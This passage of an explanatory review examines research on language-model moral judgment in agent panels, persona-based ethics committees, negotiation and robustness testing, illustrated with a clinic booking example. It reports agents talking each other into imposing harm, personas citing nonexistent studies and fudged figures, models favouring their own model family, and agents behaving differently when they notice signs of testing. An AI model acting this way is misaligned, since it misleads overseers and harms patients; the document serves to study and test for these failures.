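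A sample discussion shows how this can happen. An enemy doctor will perform lethal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one. The two agents' successive ratings of handing over a child are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The agents raise no new facts during the discussion. The first message already mentions that the parent is acting under duress, and in later messages the agents repeat the point, praise each other's nuance and treat the other's higher rating as a reason to raise their own. Each step is small, and Wang and Koch found that models were most ready to make small moves.

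Human groups shift in the same direction, and an earlier study attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues tested three explanations for the models' shift: more attention to outcomes, less attention to moral rules, and a weaker preference for doing nothing. Across all the models, the only significant change was in cases where acting brought the best outcome and broke no rule, which resembles the human pattern. Among individual models, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some actions with the worse outcome.

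Another questionnaire measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to use harm as a means. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial concern rose when they pooled the models, but their figures for individual models fit this poorly. Five of the six became significantly more accepting of harm as a means, and none became significantly more impartial. The cause of the shift is therefore unsettled. The solo models also answered only once, so some of the shift might come from going over a dilemma repeatedly, which a single model could do alone.

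For the clinic, the risk is greatest in decisions that directly impose a loss on someone, such as making the nurse stay late without the nurse's agreement. One copy of the agent might refuse to do this, while a panel of three might persuade one another to do it. A safety test of a single copy would not reveal the problem.

### Simulated stakeholders

A panel of identical models can still produce varied arguments if each member plays a different part. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system in which OpenAI's o3 model plays every member of an ethics committee. A text file for each persona sets out its principles, the questions it tends to ask, how it decides and which arguments it avoids. The personas make opening statements, reply to each other and vote in secret, and the system stores every message.

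The test case was a hospital region with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who needed one. Zohny ran two debates with six personas each. Four personas took part in both debates. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second.

| Persona in both debates | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
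|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Allocate once |

"Reassess and reallocate" lets doctors take a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse and give it to another. "Lottery for ties" gives priority to patients with the best prognosis and settles ties with a lottery that favours deprived areas and health workers. "Allocate once" also allocates by prognosis, but treatment then continues unless it becomes futile. The lottery policy won 4–2 both times, with different supporters. Zohny reports in the abstract that four continuing personas changed position, but the recorded votes show three.

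The consequentialist at least gave a reason. In the first debate it estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people. In the second, after the legal adviser had argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another might be unlawful, it added the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, and judged the lottery better. But the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a summary of the project, acknowledges that personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist and fudged numbers, so a persona can give a good kind of reason but base it on made-up figures. Zohny also ran each panel only once, and the model's answers vary somewhat at random, so a repeat with the same six personas might also have changed some votes.

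The nurse persona supported reallocation in one debate and opposed it in the other, so a hospital using it to learn what nurses think would get an answer that depended on who else was in the debate. Real nurses can change their minds too, but they can also object if the persona misrepresents them. The summary raises the question of who decides whether a persona is representative, and suggests peer review.

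Ethicists could check whether the Kantian persona follows Kant, but they are less qualified to check the disability-rights advocate. Language models tend to produce stereotyped pictures of social groups, so a persona that sounds right to outsiders may be wrong in ways that only members of the group would notice. Disabled people could edit that persona's file, compare its votes with their own, and record where they disagree among themselves. Without a check like this, the hospital could claim to have consulted disabled people when it had only used o3's output.

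### Bargaining over what is fair

Agents on a panel may also have to settle on a division that none of them would have chosen. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, simulated 600 negotiations over intensive-care beds, medicines, nursing hours and other hospital resources. Each negotiation had eight patients, two agents and three rounds. One agent had documents setting out an ethical theory, while the other was either neutral or instructed to favour some demographic groups over clinical need.

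One of their measures is the share of needs met for the worst-served patient. When the first agent followed Rawls in putting the worst-off first, its final proposal scored 0.668 against a neutral partner and 0.593 against a biased one. The biased partner's own final proposal scored only 0.061 against this agent, but 0.503 against an agent that gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients. So the biased agent's proposals seem to depend a good deal on whom it argues with, but the fair-minded agent also concedes something to a biased partner.

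Chaki and colleagues conclude that two agents can jointly reach a fairer allocation than either would alone. Their averages don't establish this, because they are based on each agent's separate final proposal, not on a division that both accepted. A hospital with proposals scoring 0.593 and 0.061 would still have to choose one. The measure is also generous, since it counts a need as met if the patient gets any of the resource, even one hour of nursing. The agent that favoured disadvantaged patients scored highest by Rawls's standard, at 0.743, ahead of the agent given Rawls's theory, so giving an agent a principle doesn't ensure that its proposals serve that principle.

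A related question is whether ethical instructions make agents pay more attention to one another. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) ran more than 600 simulations, each with ten agents under growing social pressure over 16 turns. The agents received either no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as thoughtful and empathetic. Fukui counted how often agents named each other or referred to each other's circumstances.

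The average count varied widely between models. In English, it was 265 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 123 for Qwen3, 72 for Llama 3.3 and 54 for GPT-4o mini. Much of Sonnet's lead came from writing more, and per 1,000 characters Qwen3 was slightly ahead. These counts combine all the types of instruction, so they don't show what effect the instructions had. Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, how closely agents echoed the wording of their instructions barely correlated (0.06) with how often they recognised others. With so few combinations, the analysis could have missed a modest link, and naming someone is a crude sign of taking them seriously. Still, a panel member can repeat the rule "respect minority opinions" without considering what the minority thinks.

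Developers can also train a model to settle disagreements. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, had Qwen3-14B negotiate with a frozen copy of itself over 1,100 invented dilemmas. The two had opposing aims, such as cutting costs and raising quality, and up to seven turns to agree. Another model judged whether they had agreed and scored the solution, giving zero if they had not.

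On new conflicts, a judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 57–63% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The average number of rounds needed fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. Their scoring gives some reason for this concern, since a negotiator gets no credit for rightly refusing a bad deal.

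One of their examples shows how a settlement can leave the conflict unresolved. A therapist's client confesses to a crime that someone else is in prison for. One agent defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which it says ensures that the innocent person goes free. The proposal satisfies both sides only if the client confesses. If the client refuses, the therapist still faces the original choice, and the agents have not said what to do.

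### Setting up a panel

**Mixed or identical models.** If the clinic wants a panel to catch errors, it has good reason to mix models, since copies of one model may add almost nothing. But a mixed panel isn't always more accurate than its best member. On another set of Kohli's language questions, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. When the clinic can check answers later, as with triage, it may do better to find the most accurate model and use that. It can't check answers to moral questions this way, so the case for mixing is stronger there.

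Mixed panels can have factions, though. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more to a wrong consensus among members of their own group than to one among outsiders. An agent that discounts outsiders might also ignore them when they are right. Reasoning step by step removed most of the effect. The clinic could also hide which model wrote each message.

Collecting each member's answer privately before the discussion prevents the first speaker from setting everyone else's view, and gives the clinic a baseline for spotting later changes. It may also capture most of the benefit of having a panel. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) both cite evidence that the gains in accuracy from debate come mainly from majority voting, which doesn't require discussion. However, a model may stick to its first answer, as GPT-4.1 did. The clinic could ask for probabilities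 and reasons instead of a verdict, so that members have less to defend, although none of these experiments tested that.

On moral questions, discussion can also bring up considerations that a member missed, as ADEPT's legal adviser did. The panel needs to exchange reasons for this, but it doesn't need to agree.

**Real or simulated stakeholders.** Simulated stakeholders are easy to consult at any time, and they can suggest questions that nobody at the clinic has thought of, but they can't report facts about a particular person. A nurse persona can point out that late finishes disrupt childcare, but only the real nurse knows whether there are children to collect today, and only the real nurse can agree to stay. However, a nurse may feel unable to refuse a request from the employer's system, and the clinic can't hold a consultation over every appointment. It could use personas to draft a policy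 on late finishes, have the staff correct it, and leave the agent to ask about cases the policy doesn't settle.

**Consensus or recorded dissent.** The clinic needs one decision about the slot, but its panel doesn't have to be unanimous. Instructions to seek consensus made models change their verdicts more often, and training that scores disagreement as zero may teach them to hide it. Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld, as the title of a 2026 paper states. *Minority Sentinel* adds that debate can expose a mistake or suppress a correct minority, so the majority shouldn't always prevail.

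Suppose the panel prefers Ben by four votes to one, and the dissenter points out that Ana wrote she can't keep water down. The other four may have read the same line and missed what it implies. Unless the record includes the dissenter's reason as well as the vote, the clinic won't know to phone Ana before it gives the slot away.

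## Testing whether a system tracks the right things

An agent can mention the nurse in every explanation it writes and still choose as if the nurse didn't exist. To find out what the agent's decisions depend on, the clinic has to change one thing about a case at a time and see whether the decision changes. The decision should depend on facts such as how ill Ana is, but not on details such as a name or the order of two sentences.

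The table gives a pair of changes for each kind of tracking. Each pair starts from the usual case, in which Ana gets the slot because her expected gain of 4.4 is greater than Ben's 5 minus the nurse's 1.

| What the agent tracks | Change that should matter | Change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Ben's visit would end before closing time, so Ben should get the slot | The prompt leaves out the nurse but still says that Ben's visit would run past closing time |
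| What others believe | Ben's assistant hears that a slot is free, so the agent should expect Ben to wait | Only the agent hears that a slot is free |
| What others want | Ben's assistant hears about today's slot and still prefers tomorrow | The booking page lists tomorrow's slots first |
| Itself | Its triage is right 80% of the time, not 95%, so it should ask Ana about her symptoms | The triage tool gets a new name |
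| Welfare | The chance that Ana's case is urgent is 0.2, not 0.3, so Ben should get the slot | The prompt gives a 0.7 chance that the case is routine instead of a 0.3 chance that it is urgent |
| Agents that respond | The neighbouring clinic stops sharing its slots | The neighbouring clinic changes its name |
| Other AI agents | Ben's assistant has exaggerated before, so the agent should lower its estimate of Ben's gain | The assistant's messages show a different model name |

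The agent has to pass both kinds of test. If it always picked Ana, it would never react to a name, but it would also ignore how ill she was.

These tests work best near the threshold where the right choice changes. Ana's option becomes better than Ben's when the chance of urgency exceeds 0.25, so the agent should pick Ben at 0.2 and Ana at both 0.3 and 0.9. Testing only at 0.3 and 0.9 would not show whether the agent had noticed the difference between them, unless the tester also collected the agent's estimates. Name swaps also work best near the threshold, because a small bias changes the decision only there.

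The test for who is affected removes the nurse from the prompt in two ways. In the first version, nobody has to stay late. In the second, the prompt leaves out the nurse but keeps the late finish, so the agent should work out that somebody will have to stay. If it gives Ben the slot, it was relying on the prompt to list the stakeholders. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) raises a similar worry about moral tests that point out the relevant features of a story in advance, and uses new scenarios that mix those features with irrelevant details.

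Belief tests need separate scores for naming what Ben's assistant believes and for using that belief, because models that are good at naming a belief often fail to use it. Tests of self-knowledge need to compare the agent's predictions about itself with its predictions about AI agents in general, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models' general predictions were at least as accurate as their predictions about themselves.

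### Facts that may matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims family members. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

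A survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas found that people's judgments shifted in the same direction. But people shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8.3 points), while the models on average showed the reverse order. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemma did not necessarily react to the changes as people did.

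Whether such a shift is a success depends on one's moral view. A parent may owe more to their own child than to a stranger, but the clinic's agent should not favour Ana because she is the manager's daughter. A version that vividly describes screams may involve no more harm than the first version. Before it runs a test, the clinic should therefore write down which facts ought to count, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever the agent does.

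### Changes in wording

Small changes in presentation can alter a model's moral choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas in opposite wordings. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. In some runs the model has to agree or disagree that he should rob it, and in others that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the robbery, so a consistent model should show about the same support under both wordings.

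| Models | Support under "should" | Support under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with both the statement and its negation about three quarters of the time. Larger models could be just as inconsistent on a single dilemma. In the robbery case, the US models' support rose from 40% to 98%.

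Part of this comes from the scoring. Two trained annotators read 198 of the answers in full, including the reasoning. Of the 102 that the agree-or-disagree score had counted as support, 39 did not support the action. In 13% of the answers they read, the reasoning contradicted the model's decision. By the agree-or-disagree score, average support across the 16 models rises from about 28% with the "should" wording to 42% with "should not", but by the annotators' reading it falls from 34% to 26%. Individual models may still be unstable, but the clinic would misjudge how unstable they are if it recorded only yes or no.

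Using a language model as the grader brings its own errors. Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o mini, which matched the annotators 81% of the time but never marked an answer as uncertain or as a refusal. Zhu and Lazar graded the same answers against pairs of criteria that made the same moral point, one written by philosophers and the other by a model. The answers met the philosophers' version less often.

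The clinic also needs to know how often its agent changes its judgment when the case stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit.

| Change | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None; three identical runs | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as different weather | 7.5% |
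| Hints that one side is to blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than running the same prompt again. Retelling the story made a large difference, though some of it may be reasonable, since a neutral narrator is more trustworthy than someone defending themselves. Differences caused by moving identical instructions cannot be justified this way. The last figure is less certain because another model had to sort free-form advice into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

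The verdict that nobody was at fault was the least stable. It changed in 54% of tests of edits, hints and retellings, while the verdict that the other person was at fault changed in 8.9%. Verdicts change easily in close cases, such as the choice between Ana and Ben.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Four reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but these models are all old by now. In Elkins and Chun's study, the largest gap in support across four wordings was 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it.

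### Acting and letting things happen

Suppose the booking system will give Ben the slot at noon unless the agent steps in. Ana should still get it, as she should when the agent has to make the booking itself. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that a chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases but the version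 without chatbot training had neither. Training a model to give answers that users like may therefore have introduced these biases.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times, first to giving the word and then to objecting, leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

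| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely preferred inaction, but it was less consistent than Claude because it often intervened both times. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, so these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. The eight models in their main comparison said "no" both times in 30% of the selected scenarios, against 17% of a random sample. "No" also means inaction in every scenario, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for saying "no". Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction would separate the two.

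Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%. But double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%, so consistent answers increased only from 64% to 72%. Asking a model to answer, argue the opposite and answer again raised double "no" answers to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early "no" leads the model to justify inaction afterwards.

### Irrelevant details

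A patient who begins by complaining about the car park should get the same triage as one who doesn't. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 stories and pictures irrelevant to the dilemmas that followed, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They tested the stories on three small models and GPT-4.1. In dilemmas without a clear answer, adding a story changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average.

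In clear cases, adding an unpleasant story lowered Llama 3.2 3B's chance of choosing the right action by 30 percentage points. But for all four models, unpleasant stories lowered this chance by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind. When Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour, however, it was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one. A good test of irrelevant details therefore needs both the original prompt and a neutral passage for comparison.

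Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the small models. GPT-4.1 generally shifted less than the others.

Newer models look steadier on a related task. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, and used a separate program to score how similar in meaning the new lists were to the originals. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

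A model could list the same features and still reach a different verdict, so these results don't contradict the others. The averages could also hide that a model left someone out. If nine of ten features match at 0.87 and the nurse's best match is only 0.6, the average is still 0.84. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would score perfectly.

### How many sessions a label swap needs

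To test for favouritism, the clinic can show its agent the same kind of request under two model names and compare how often each gets the slot. Some gap will appear by chance. Suppose the clinic wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a gap that isn't there (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The number of sessions it needs for each name is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

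*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates under the two names. The 1.96 comes from the 5%, and the 0.84 from the 80%. For two of the rates in the purchasing experiment, 51% and 15%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.250 + 0.128) ÷ 0.130, or about 23.

| Rates under the two names | Gap | Sessions per name |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 15% | 36 points | about 23 |
| 38% and 25% | 13 points | about 200 |
| 30% and 25% | 5 points | about 1,250 |

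The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed. Small audits can therefore reliably detect only large biases. With 20 sessions per name, the clinic would have about a one in seven chance of detecting the 13-point gap, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. The measured gap would have to be about 30 points to be statistically significant, so if the audit did detect the bias, the estimate would be more than twice the true size. Yet even a 5-point bias would change who gets the slot in about 50 of every 1,000 such decisions.

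The sessions should also cover many different cases, because 200 runs of one message measure bias only on that message. Running each case under both names and comparing the answers pair by pair usually reduces the number of sessions needed. If the clinic tests 20 pairs of names at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if its agent is unbiased. Elkins and Chun ran 224 tests of their wordings, and 62% showed an effect even after they corrected for such false alarms.

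### Causes, signs of testing and long tasks

Suppose the agent books Ana and says it did so because of her fever. The clinic can delete the fever from her message and run the case again. If Ana still gets the slot, the fever was not necessary for the decision. If Ben gets it, mentioning the fever mattered, but perhaps only because it made Ana's message longer and the agent gives longer messages more attention.

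*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader version of this difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may reach a good moral answer by reasoning about the case or by reproducing patterns in its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the grounds that an imitation of reasoning should fail under questioning. But a fluent model might successfully defend a reason that played no part in its choice.

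Evidence from inside the model can help test an agent's explanation. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to sensitivity to context, and adjusting it made a model more or less easily swayed. Researchers could similarly replace the activations that represent Ana's fever with those from a message that doesn't mention one, without changing her words. If she still gets the slot, the agent's explanation is doubtful. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents its model won't have, and activations that seem to represent a fever may represent other things too.

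An agent may also behave differently when it notices signs of a test, such as round numbers or the same message arriving twice with one name changed. Running more sessions wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same signs. The clinic could instead take real requests from its records, change one detail in each, and run them through a copy of the agent whose decisions reach no patient. It could also add obvious signs of testing to half of them. If the agent favours its own model family less in that half, the clinic should distrust its earlier tests, which contained similar signs. A developer could also suppress whatever internal signal distinguishes tests from ordinary use and check whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the developer may have suppressed the wrong signal.

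Most of these experiments use a single question in a fresh conversation, but the clinic's agent makes many connected decisions in a day. If it has a 2% chance of misjudging each of 50 decisions, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. In practice the mistakes may not be independent, because a wrong note about what Ben's assistant knows can cause errors in every later prediction about Ben.

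The clinic could simulate whole days with several agents and change a fact partway through. If the nurse agrees at three o'clock to stay late, for example, the four o'clock booking should reflect that. Decisions within a day affect each other, so each day counts as one session in the formula, and finding a 13-point gap would take about 200 simulated days per name. Once the agent is in use, the clinic can keep checking whether equally ill patients wait equally long whichever assistant writes for them.
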